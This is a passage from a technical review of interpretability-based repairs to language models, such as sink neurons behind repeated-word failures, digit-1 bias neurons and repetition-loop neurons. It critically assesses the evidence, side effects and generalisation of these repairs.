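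Suppose a prompt contains $k$ other tokens followed by $n$ copies of one word, and each copy supplies the vector $u$. At the last copy, the output of a head in the first layer is

$$o = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j u_j + \Big(1 - \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\Big)\, u$$

As $n$ grows, the copies take up more of the weight and $o$ approaches $u$, which is what the word would produce if it were the first token. Suppose there are five other tokens and each gets 20 times the weight of a single copy. With 100 copies, the other tokens have 50% of the weight. With 1,000 copies they have 9%, and with 4,000 they have 2.4%. Information about position doesn't prevent this, because these models use position to set the weights and leave $u$ unchanged.

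Yona and colleagues prove that the difference between a model's output for a word repeated $n$ times and its output for the word alone shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$ in a one-layer model, and goes to zero in deeper models as $n$ grows. They then gave LLaMA-2 the words "cat", "dog", "the" and "bla", each repeated 500 times, and the first attention layer's output came close to its output for the word alone. Once the two outputs are close enough, the sink neurons also fire on the copies, and later heads attend to each copy as if it were a first token.

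| Model | Repetitions needed | Layer, counting from 0 | Sink neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | 450 | 2 | 7003 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1,000 | 1 | 7890 and 10411 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4,000 | 1 | 198 and 2427 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 1,200 | 1 | 7310 and 8572 |

To find these neurons, Yona and colleagues ranked candidates by the size of the vector each added at the first token, then set them to zero. This shrank the states of both the first token and the repeated words, which is good evidence that these neurons cause the huge states. How misplaced attention leads to unrelated text is less well explained. One possibility, which follows from the proof, is that if the state at the last copy resembles that of a lone "poem", the model will write whatever might follow "poem" at the start of a document.

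Some words, including "Another", "bit" and "dust", didn't trigger the sink neurons in LLaMA-2 however many times the test repeated them, even though the proof covers every word. The proof only describes what happens as $n$ goes to infinity, so the first layer's output for these words may still have been too far from $u$ at the lengths tested. This is more likely than the words failing to trigger the neurons even when they come first, since 99.65% of LLaMA-2's vocabulary triggers them in that position and the exceptions are mostly rare characters. More repetitions could show whether the first explanation is right, although LLaMA-2 can only read 4,096 tokens.

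### Overwriting the neuron at later positions

The repair leaves the sink neuron's value at the first token unchanged. While the model reads the prompt, a short program records the neuron's value at the second token, which is usually ordinary, and writes it into all later positions, including those of the tokens the model generates. The program overwrites only one of the two quantities that the neuron multiplies, which is enough to keep both from being large at once. The printed code for LLaMA-2 changes only neuron 7890.

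The second token's value isn't always safe to copy. LLaMA prompts normally begin with a special start token, but if someone leaves it out and the prompt opens with "poem poem", the first attention layer averages two identical vectors at the second position. The second "poem" then gets the same mark as the first, and the program would copy its abnormal value to every later position. Using the neuron's average value on ordinary text would avoid this.

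Setting the neuron to zero at every position would also stop it from firing on repeated words, but it would remove the first token's special state, which the model needs. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what happens without the huge entries by changing at most four numbers in LLaMA-2-7B's residual stream:

| Change to the huge entries | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|
| None | 68.95% |
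| Set to zero | 36.75% |
| Set to their average | 68.94% |

Zeroing the same number of medium-sized entries did no harm. The entries that did cause damage when zeroed are part of the residual stream, not neurons, but they first appear in the layer that contains Yona and colleagues' sink neurons. Zeroing those neurons everywhere would therefore probably do similar damage.

Other experiments support this. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, switched off five units in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from about 11 to 1.5 million. Their units include more than feed-forward neurons, so the five may not be the sink neurons. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed a few weights that earlier work had linked to such huge entries. In OLMo-7B,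 another open model, perplexity rose from 9.6 to about 42,000.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that zeroing the huge entries barely harms some models but does harm others, including LLaMA-2-7B. Permanently removing the neuron would be a bad repair for a model like LLaMA-2-7B. The repair has to distinguish between positions, which is why Yona and colleagues' version runs as extra code alongside the model.

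### What the tests of the repair show

Yona and colleagues checked for side effects on five standard benchmarks in three of the four models. The changes are in percentage points:

| Benchmark | LLaMA-1-7B | LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
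| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC (school science) | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Most of these changes are small. The largest, on TruthfulQA, is 15 fewer correct answers out of 817, which could be due to chance. But Mistral's scores fell on all five benchmarks, so the repair may slightly worsen that model's performance.

The repair probably changes how LLaMA-2 processes almost all text, which makes the results for that model more informative than they look. In LLaMA-2-7B, the first full stop or line break usually gets a huge state, as the first token does, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace this to the same amplification process. Overwriting the sink neuron after the first token should weaken that second sink. The scores barely changed, so the model apparently doesn't need the second sink as long as the first token keeps its huge state.

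The evidence that the repair prevents the failure is much weaker. Yona and colleagues show LLaMA-1's outputs for two repeated words, before and after the repair, but report no success rate. To measure one, someone could repeat each of several hundred words a fixed number of times and count how often the model keeps repeating the word with and without the repair. The test should include words that never triggered the sink neurons, since success on those words can't be due to the repair.

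Even if the repair always worked, it would not fix the problem in the first layer, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge. That layer's outputs for 1,000 and 1,001 copies of a word would still be almost identical. A repaired model might therefore repeat "poem" faithfully but still be unable to stop after exactly 1,000 copies.

Training a model differently can largely prevent the sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues gave attention heads a gate that lets them output nothing, so excess attention no longer had to go to a sink. The huge states largely disappeared too, with little effect on how well the model predicted text. But the researchers didn't test whether such a model can repeat a word thousands of times.

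### Why this explanation is stronger than the one for decimals

Unlike Transluce's explanation of the decimal error, Yona and colleagues' explanation does not rely on neuron labels. They prove that in any model of this design, a long run of one word must eventually resemble a lone first token, and they then use experiments to identify the neurons that respond to this resemblance.

An explanation of this kind also leads to testable predictions. For example, the states of the copies should grow with the number of repetitions, and they did for the three words that Yona and colleagues plotted in LLaMA-2. The Bible-verse explanation leads to predictions too, but Transluce didn't test them.

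Some details still come from observation. LLaMA-2's first layer singles out the first token by attending to other tokens, but this mechanism didn't appear in the other three models. The proof also can't predict which neurons will respond or how many repetitions a model needs.

### Lists that never end

Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google, has the opposite problem of sometimes repeating itself when it shouldn't. When asked to list the 88 constellations, the small E2B version gets most of the first 47 right and then writes "Volans" 41 times. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried to repair this by permanently changing the weights of a few neurons.

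Reversing the sign of one neuron's output in E2B eliminated all 13 loops in 128 answers, but Lazaridis and colleagues had used the same prompts to choose the neuron. In 96 answers to other prompts, the change prevented 5 of the 6 original loops but caused 3 new ones, leaving 4. Also strengthening a second neuron reduced the loops from 6 to 1, but the model's lists became less complete.

Zeroing three neurons worked better in the larger E4B version. Loops on the new prompts fell from 18 to 2 out of 96, and the lists stayed about as complete as before. Zeroing any of five random sets of three neurons from the same layer worked less well, so the choice of neurons mattered. But all the loops came from reworded versions of the original prompts, so this is weak evidence that the repair works on different tasks.

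The single E2B neuron also works very differently from a sink neuron. Zeroing it at one position changes the probability of the repeated word by less than 0.0001, but Lazaridis and colleagues think these small effects accumulate over hundreds of tokens. Even zeroing the three neurons in its layer that most strongly promoted the loop left 4 of the 13 original loops in place, apparently because other neurons could sustain them.

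*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) found similar redundancy in six neurons that help a model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing any one had almost no effect, but removing all six substantially changed the model's predictions. Sink neurons are easier to repair individually because one or two of them produce nearly all of the huge state.

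## How many answers does a repair correct, and how many does it spoil?

Switching off about 50 neurons that push Qwen2.5-7B towards writing the digit 1 corrected 5% of its answers to one set of arithmetic questions and spoiled nearly 6%. Shao, Lu and Yang (*Benford's Curse*, 2025) ran the experiment on four models to find out whether a preference for that digit causes arithmetic errors.

### A preference for the digit 1

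Numbers in ordinary text start with 1 more often than with any other digit. According to Benford's law, which fits many kinds of data, the probability that a number starts with the digit $d$ is

$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

or about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. Shao and colleagues counted the digits in 22.4 terabytes of text collected for training open models and found a similar skew.

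A model trained on such text might tend to write 1 when unsure of a digit. To test this, Shao and colleagues built a benchmark of seven tasks with over 1,000 questions each. The tasks include arithmetic, linear equations, rounding roots to the nearest integer and continuing number sequences. Each digit from 0 to 9 appears equally often in the right answers, so an unbiased model should write each one about 10% of the time. All six models tested wrote too many small digits. Mistral-7B, for example, often wrote 1 more than 12% of the time. The skew was even stronger at the first wrong digit of each wrong answer.

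That last result has another possible explanation. The results of multiplying and dividing many different numbers tend to follow Benford's law, so a model that miscalculates may produce wrong answers that start with 1 even if it has no preference for that digit.

### Choosing the neurons

Using the logit lens, Shao and colleagues found that the preference for 1 emerges mainly in the last few layers, and that the feed-forward parts of those layers contribute most of it. They then looked for the neurons responsible. Applying the model's final scoring step to a single neuron's contribution ranks every token in the vocabulary by how much the neuron favours it. The digit selectivity score for 1 compares the rank of "1" with the ranks of all ten digits:

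$$\text{selectivity}(1) = \frac{\text{rank}(0) + \text{rank}(1) + \dots + \text{rank}(9)}{\text{rank}(1)}$$

If a neuron ranks "1" in 20th place and the other nine digits around 5,000th, its score is about 2,250. If it ranks all ten digits around 20th, its score is about 10.

The score doesn't depend on how strongly the neuron fires. Multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change its ranking of the tokens, so a neuron gets the same score at an activation of 0.01 as at 10. Some of the highest-scoring neurons may therefore contribute little to the answer.

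Shao and colleagues switched off the 0.01% of neurons with the highest scores for 1, about 53 of the 530,432 in Qwen2.5-7B. These neurons may have other functions, so the researchers switched them off only while the model was writing digits. At those steps they also restricted its output to digits.

This restriction makes it harder to tell what switching off the neurons did. Without it, the altered model might sometimes have written a space or ended a number too early, so the damage could be greater than the results show. The restriction might also change some answers by itself, depending on how the program decides that a digit should come next. Running the model with the restriction but with every neuron left on would show whether it does.

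### Corrected answers and net accuracy change

The net accuracy change is the share of all questions that a repair corrects minus the share that it spoils. Shao and colleagues report the share corrected and the net change on four of their seven tasks, and the share spoiled follows by subtraction. Each cell below gives corrected − spoiled = net change, as a percentage of all questions in the task:

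| Model | Evaluating functions | Linear equations | Integer roots | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.36 − 1.13 = +0.23 | 0.76 − 0.27 = +0.49 | 0.19 − 0.04 = +0.15 | 0.18 − 0.18 = 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.22 − 1.06 = +0.16 | 1.94 − 1.75 = +0.19 | 0.35 − 0.43 = −0.08 | 0.54 − 1.96 = −1.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.49 − 2.27 = +1.22 | 5.05 − 4.37 = +0.68 | 4.96 − 5.76 = −0.80 | 4.73 − 3.39 = +1.34 |
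| Gemma 2 9B | 1.69 − 2.09 = −0.40 | 2.14 − 1.85 = +0.29 | 1.94 − 1.90 = +0.04 | 1.16 − 0.63 = +0.53 |

On average, the intervention corrected 2.0% of answers and spoiled 1.8%.

Qwen's results on integer roots show that a repair can change many answers while barely changing overall accuracy. Out of every 1,000 questions, the unmodified model got about 198 right. Switching off the neurons corrected about 50 wrong answers and spoiled about 58 right ones, leaving about 190 right, a net change of −0.80 percentage points. The repair corrected 6% of the model's errors but spoiled 29% of its right answers, so counting only the corrections would make it look successful.

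A simple way to check whether a net change could be due to chance is to treat each changed answer as a coin toss. If the repair corrects $c$ answers and spoils $s$, we compute

$$z = \frac{c - s}{\sqrt{c + s}}$$

and a value between −2 and 2 is unremarkable. For Qwen's integer roots, $z$ is −8/√108, or about −0.8. If every task had 1,000 questions, none of the gains in the table would reach 2. The result that is hardest to attribute to chance is a loss, since Mistral had about 5 answers corrected and 20 spoiled on number sequences, for a $z$ of −3. Some tasks have more than 1,000 questions, which would push these values somewhat further from zero.

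The net changes are also less certain than their two decimal places suggest. An appendix to the same paper gives accuracies for the same models, tasks and share of neurons, but 14 of the 16 net changes differ from those in the main results. In the appendix, Qwen's net change is −1.55 instead of −0.80 on integer roots, and −0.39 instead of +0.68 on linear equations. The average over all 16 is +0.01 instead of +0.16.

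Shao and colleagues always had the models pick the most probable token, so repeated runs should give nearly identical text. The scoring may be one source of the discrepancy, because they used another language model to find the final answer in each response. In a test on a different model, Singh (2026, *Certifying Compressed Language Models*) raised the measured accuracy of the same outputs from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the rule for extracting the final answer.

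### What do the corrected answers show about the cause?

Shao and colleagues present their method as a way to study what causes errors, not as a general repair, and say it may spoil some right answers. They argue that the corrections are unlikely to be coincidental because the problems take several steps to solve.

But having several steps makes accidental corrections more likely, since a small disturbance at any step can change the final answer. Singh compared two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B, which store the same weights with slightly different rounding, on 1,000 school maths problems. Switching from one version to the other changed 9.1% of answers from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. More answers changed from wrong to right than in any of Shao and colleagues' tests, even though the switch wasn't meant to repair anything. Rewording questions has a similar effect. *perturber*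 (2026), which describes a tool for making small edits to text, reports that swapping easily confused words changed about 50 answers in each model tested, with almost no net effect on accuracy.

A random disturbance to a model often corrects roughly as many answers as it spoils, even though there are usually more ways to be wrong than right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) explains why, using the margin between the probabilities of a model's first and second choices on multiple-choice questions. In Llama 2 70B, the average margin was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones, so wrong answers were easier to change. One way of compressing this model changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. With four options, at least a third of the changed wrong answers would typically become right, so the numbers of corrected and spoiled answers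 are roughly equal.

Corrected answers alone therefore can't show that a repair works. They do show that the intervention changed those answers, and the details of each change give some evidence of how. Several printed examples fit the digit-1 explanation well. One model reached 5856 ÷ 366 and wrote 161, but wrote 16 with the neurons off. Another miscopied 14100 as 14110, but copied it correctly with the neurons off. In a third example, the original answer had 71 in place of 70 and −1161 in place of −1160. Switching off the neurons corrected only the second mistake, although the paper marks the result as correct.

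Shao and colleagues write that most of the corrected answers had originally contained wrong small digits, but they give no count. Errors skew towards small digits anyway, so corrections made by chance would show the same pattern. A better test would compare how often the corrected errors and the remaining errors began with a wrong 1. If the neurons simply raise the score of 1, the answers spoiled by switching them off should mostly go wrong at places where the right digit was 1.

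Two of the results fit the explanation poorly. In Mistral-7B, switching off the neurons reduced the share of 1s on integer roots from 21.64% to 10.70%, almost exactly the correct share, but accuracy fell from 0.93% to 0.85%. The bias toward 1 evidently wasn't what prevented the model from finding roots. In Qwen, switching off half as many neurons corrected more answers on three of the four tasks, including 6.90% on integer roots instead of 4.96%, even though it usually reduced the share of 1s by less. If removing the bias caused the corrections, we would expect a larger reduction in 1s to correct more answers.

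A comparison with other neurons would help, but Shao and colleagues report none. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) makes such a comparison for 26 sparse autoencoder features associated with a model correcting itself partway through an answer. Switching them off reduced the rate of self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features that were active equally often and equally strongly raised it slightly, to 4.2%. A similar test for the digit-1 experiment would be to switch off the same number of neurons that favour 7. If this corrected as many answers, the neurons' preference for 1 would have little to do with the corrections.

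### Switching off the most influential neurons

Other researchers have obtained much larger net gains by choosing which neurons to switch off based on the resulting accuracy. In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) suspected that some of the neurons that most influence a model's answers support shortcuts, which work on some datasets but fail on others.

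Their method starts with ten questions from a task. For each question $q$, it takes the score $M$ of the model's top answer, whether or not that answer is right. It then scales a neuron's input weights $w$ up from zero to their full value and adds up the effect on $M$:

$$\text{influence} = w \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M(q;\, \alpha w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

A neuron's influence equals the amount by which the top answer's score would fall if only that neuron were switched off. Ali and colleagues average each neuron's influence over the ten questions and rank the neurons in each layer by this average. They then try switching off the top 5%, 10% and so on up to 40% of the neurons in a single layer, and keep the layer and percentage that give the highest accuracy on those ten questions.

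In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these shares range from 717 to 5,734 neurons. For comparison, Transluce switched off 500 in the whole network. The gains on separate test questions, in percentage points, were:

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | +1.69 | +2.96 | +4.79 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | +3.24 | +2.03 | +4.42 |
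| SST2 (positive or negative sentiment) | +3.27 | +4.48 | +2.75 |
| SST5 (sentiment on a five-point scale) | +1.87 | +2.49 | +10.32 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | +7.16 | +1.51 | +2.39 |
| Balanced COPA (cause and effect) | +6.40 | +2.20 | +0.60 |

Llama 2 7B, an older model, gained 0.67 to 7.60 points in accuracy on the five tasks Ali and colleagues gave it. Switching off random neurons in the three newer models changed accuracy by at most 0.03 or 0.04 points.

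These gains are too large and consistent to be accidental, but the comparison with random neurons may be unfair. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method tries 32 layers and 8 shares, or 256 combinations, and keeps the best. Random neurons should get the same number of tries. The search for the best layer and share needs the right answers to the ten questions, so the paper's description of the method as needing no labelled examples is true only of the ranking.

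It is less clear that the neurons supported shortcuts. A model that answers "yes" too often on BoolQ, or "neutral" too often on SST5, could gain several points if a few neurons that favour that answer were switched off. Comparing how often the model gives each answer before and after the change would show whether this happened.

One of Ali and colleagues' checks bears directly on repairs that start from errors. They repeated the procedure on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using only questions that the model had answered wrongly:

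| Questions used to choose the neurons | BoolQ | SST2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified model) | 75.19% | 88.87% |
| Random | 82.35% | 92.14% |
| Answered correctly | 85.25% | 92.14% |
| Answered wrongly | 79.81% | 87.50% |

Using wrong answers gave the worst results, and on SST2 it left the model less accurate than before. Ali and colleagues suggest that errors have many different causes, so the neurons behind them have less in common. Another possible explanation is that if the model got all ten questions wrong before the repair, the search could count the answers a repair corrected but not the ones it spoiled. Choosing neurons by how many known errors switching them off corrects has the same weakness.

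The result for correctly answered questions is puzzling for a similar reason. A model that starts with ten right answers out of ten can't improve on them, so the search couldn't detect a gain, yet BoolQ accuracy rose by ten points. This suggests that the ranking of neurons produced much of the improvement, or that the choice among equally good combinations was lucky.

Ali and colleagues don't report how many right answers their method spoiled. On SST2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained about 29 correct answers out of 872, which could mean 29 corrected and none spoiled, or 60 corrected and 31 spoiled. They chose a different set of neurons for each task and tested each altered model only on that task, so the model that improved on BoolQ may have become worse at MMLU.

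### Testing for side effects

A repair should first be tested on new questions from the same task, with separate counts of corrected and spoiled answers. The sample also has to be large enough. A small test that finds no significant loss doesn't show that there is none. To show that accuracy has stayed within a margin $m$ of its original value, Singh calculates that the number of questions should be at least

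$$n \approx \frac{6.18\, p}{m^2}$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that change between right and wrong in either direction. This gives an 80% chance of success if the true net change is zero. In Qwen's integer-root test, $p$ was 10.7%, so a margin of 2 percentage points would take about 1,660 questions and a margin of 1 point about 6,600. A repair that changes many answers therefore needs a larger test, even if its net effect is close to zero.

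The related tasks used to test a repair should include some where the neurons normally help. For the digit-1 neurons, these would be tasks on ordinary text, where 1 is the most common first digit and many years start with it. The benchmark contains equal numbers of every digit, so a preference for 1 is never a useful guess there. A model without these neurons might copy dates or prices less accurately, and none of the four tasks would detect this. Shao and colleagues' benchmark also has three simpler tasks, one on addition and subtraction, one on multiplication and one on division, but they report no results for these with the neurons off.

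General ability should also be tested, especially if the repair is permanent, because Qin and colleagues found that losing a handful of units can wreck a model. Multiple-choice benchmarks are a reasonable start. Yona and colleagues reported small net changes on them after the repeated-word repair, but these could hide larger numbers of corrected and spoiled answers that cancel out. Multiple-choice questions can also miss damage to longer replies. Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models with almost unchanged benchmark accuracy did clearly worse in two-turn conversations, as judged by both GPT-4 and the researchers themselves.

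They also recommend measuring how far the altered model's token probabilities have moved from the original's, using the KL divergence. Average measures of text prediction can stay the same when some probabilities rise and others fall, but the KL divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. It should be low everywhere for a compressed model, but a repaired model has to differ from the original on the questions the original got wrong, so its KL divergence should be high on those questions and close to zero on unrelated text.

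## Does a repair carry over to other questions, wordings and models?

A repair that spoils few correct answers may still work only on the questions researchers used to find it. Trying it on other cases also tests the explanation behind it, because if certain neurons cause an error, switching them off should help wherever the model makes the same mistake for the same reason.

### Four steps away from the original question

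For the decimal error, the narrowest test of whether a repair carries over is to change the numbers, for example to 7.6 and 7.43. A slightly broader test is to change the wording, for example by asking which of two prices is higher.

If the Bible-verse neurons also cause errors in tasks less like the original comparison, such as the subtraction 10.9 − 10.11, switching them off should correct those errors too.

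Carrying a repair over to another model is the largest step. Neuron 7003 in one model does not correspond to neuron 7003 in another, so usually only the method of finding the neurons can carry over.

| Repair | Other numbers or words | Other wordings | Other tasks with the same cause | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal (500 neurons off) | 1,280 questions, but the shorter number is always larger | Two templates, no separate results | No test | No test |
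| Repeated word | Output shown for two words | No test | No test | Similar neurons in four models, repaired output shown for one |
| Counting (one block averaged) | Right for 8, 9 and 11 apples, wrong for 10, 12 and 15 | No test | No test | Zeroing a similar block failed in a smaller model |
| Digit 1 | Large question sets, with about as many answers spoiled as corrected | No test | Four tasks, average net change near zero | Four models, each with its own neurons |

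Sandoval's attention repair adds little to the decimal row. The model failed on two of the five pairs in that test, and the repair corrected only one of them. The digit-1 repair has been tested most widely and shows the smallest benefit. The other repairs might also show smaller benefits if they were tested as widely.

### From one number to others

An experiment in Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* shows what can go wrong when researchers choose components using a single question. The question was how the language model GPT-2 Small continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where any two-digit number above 11 makes sense. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, trained a second network to rewrite the outputs of the feed-forward layers as sparse features. It picked the features that contributed most to the ten most likely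 continuations, then measured what they did for about 100 other starting years.

One of these features had an effect only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714, so switching it off would have no effect for a war that began in 1750. Another promoted large numbers regardless of the starting year, so it could promote "62" even for a war that began in 1790. Earlier researchers had used many prompts to choose neurons in the same model. The three neurons that Goodfire shows from that work promoted years after the starting year and suppressed those before it, as a real comparison requires.

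Some components keep their role when the numbers change. Bhardia and colleagues found that the same two attention heads in Qwen2.5-3B, heads 5 and 7 of layer 24, had the largest effects when the model compared whole numbers of two, four or eight digits. But in all three cases, copying the first digit of each number between runs also changed the answer. Random numbers of equal length usually differ in their first digit, so the heads may mainly pass on which first digit is larger. If so, they might play no part in comparing 9.8 and 9.11, which both start with 9.

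### Removing gender from a classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran one of the better tests of whether a repair works on inputs unlike those used to find it. They put a linear classifier on top of a language model, either Pythia-70M or Gemma-2-2B, to classify the subject of a short biography as a professor or a nurse.

All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by recognising gender alone. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. A classifier that used only gender would get half right, but none of the male nurses or female professors.

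Marks and colleagues used attribution to find the sparse autoencoder features that most affected the classifier's decisions, 67 in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. They examined each feature, judged 55 of Pythia's and 43 of Gemma's irrelevant to the person's profession, and set those to zero. One of these features promoted words associated with women. The worst group in the table is the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy.

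| Version of the classifier | Pythia, overall | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, overall | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Random features off | 61.8% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| Irrelevant features off | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Neurons off, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 5.6% |
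| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

The repaired and retrained classifiers did about as well as ones trained on balanced data, even though the repair used no examples of male nurses or female professors. The test could also have exposed a classifier that used gender as a shortcut, because gender and profession suggest different answers for half of the people in it. In Transluce's decimal questions, the right answer is always the number with fewer digits, so they could not expose a model that picks its answer that way.

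Neurons worked much worse than features. Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of the neurons, so they gave up judging them by hand and used the balanced data to choose them instead. This gave the neuron version an unfair advantage, but it still did worse. The neurons that carried the most information about gender were also useful for recognising professions. This overlap may be less of a problem in larger models, since Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in a recent Qwen model had one dominant role.

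A post on the Alignment Forum, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that the task, which applied the SHIFT method to the Bias in Bios dataset, was too easy. Zeroing only the 10 features that respond directly to the input tokens, before the first layer, raised Pythia's accuracy to 85.6%, close to the 88.5% from zeroing all 55. A classifier trained on biographies with words such as "she" and "Mr" deleted reached 93.7% without any change to the model's internals, but only 86.5% when it used the same layer as the original experiment.

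The method may still be useful where the unwanted information isn't tied to particular words. In the decimal error, for example, the prompt asks about 9.8 and 9.11 without mentioning verses, so there is no such word to delete.

### Does a known mechanism predict the answers to new questions?

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether understanding how a model answers a question makes it possible to predict when it will go wrong. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one of their five tasks, the model must determine whether an item's price lies between two bounds, which requires comparing the price with each bound. The researchers took this outline of the mechanism from earlier work, then searched the residual stream for where the model stores the results of the comparisons.

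For each new question, the method copies a stored result into runs on $k$ other questions that the model answered correctly. It then checks whether the answers change as they should:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{runs that give the answer the copied result calls for}}{k}$$

A high score means the model has stored a usable result, so its answer to the new question is probably right. A low score suggests it has not stored one.

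Huang and colleagues compared this method, which uses the known mechanism, with a probe trained to recognise wrong answers from the model's state at the last token of the prompt. On ordinary price questions, the probe ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 95.5% of the time, against 90.7% for this method. With a different currency format, the probe fell to 62.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while this method fell only to 85.6%. This method was the best in eight of ten such tests, which also included typos, other languages and rephrased prompts.

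The method must start from a good outline of the mechanism. On unaltered general-knowledge questions from MMLU, the model's confidence predicted its errors slightly better than the method did. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because MMLU questions share little except their multiple-choice format. For the decimal error, nobody has yet located the step that compares the digits after the point.

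Switching off components on familiar questions is a weaker guide to how a model will handle new ones. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to recognise balanced strings of brackets. A network could succeed on the training data either by checking that the brackets nest properly or by checking that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. They then tested the networks on strings such as "())(", where the two rules give different answers.

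Networks with heads that attended to where the nesting breaks usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. But switching these heads off showed that some of them made the network less likely to apply the rule, so their presence predicted the rule without causing it. Switching off a head also had effects on familiar strings that correlated only weakly with its effects on new ones.

Some one-layer networks also judged the new strings only by whether they began with an opening bracket. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have given wrong answers there. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early in training. A language model might likewise contain leftover rules for comparing numbers that it uses only on unusual questions. A repair could then pass every familiar test and still fail on those questions.

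### What do different models have in common?

Bhardia and colleagues tested four Qwen models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct on their yes-or-no questions about whole numbers. All six were sensitive to the first digit of each number. In the Qwen models, one or two heads in a middle or late layer seemed to write the result of the comparison into the residual stream. A plot of the two main directions of variation separated questions whose answer is yes from those whose answer is no only after that layer. In Llama and Gemma, the separation appeared at least several layers before the final ones and already existed when the strongest head acted.

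The researchers conclude that Qwen models share a mechanism, while the other two models spread the comparison over many components. The evidence for this spread is mixed. Copying the output of Llama's strongest head moved the answer 23% of the way to the opposite one, and copying the next head's output moved it 9%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 22% and 13%, so by this measure the effect was no more concentrated in Qwen than in Llama. The plots could also have missed information in other directions, which a probe might find.

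Even within the Qwen family, the heads are in different places, such as layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B and layer 17 of Qwen3-1.7B. Anyone repairing a second model would have to search for the heads again, though they would know what to look for.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how chat models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families judge whether a statement is true. In Llama, a single neuron in layer 18 was responsible for 53% of the model's lead for the correct answer. In each of the others, two neurons were responsible for 54% to 57%. The neurons were in different layers, but because all four models relied so heavily on one or two, a method that finds them in one model has a good chance of finding them in another.

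### When other components make up for the loss

Switching off a component can have less effect than expected because later components compensate. This is known as self-repair, though the thing it restores is the model's original behaviour, including any errors. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\,\text{score} - \Delta\,\text{direct effect}$$

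If a head adds 0.5 to a token's score directly, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models all showed self-repair when single heads were removed on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. A repair that relies on removing a component may therefore work on one question and fail on a similar one.

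Sometimes the later components overcompensated, so removing a head that had directly supported the right token made that token more likely. An improvement after an ablation therefore does not prove that the removed component had supported the wrong answer.

Part of the effect comes from a rescaling step. Before computing the scores, the model divides its final vector by a factor $S$ proportional to the vector's length. Removing a component often shortens the vector, which reduces the factor to $S'$ and enlarges everything that remains:

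$$\Delta\,\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\,\text{direct effect}$$

If the score is 15, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the score falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this step. It can make a component look unimportant, but in a model such as Llama it can't undo a repair by itself, because it multiplies every token's score by the same number and leaves their order unchanged.

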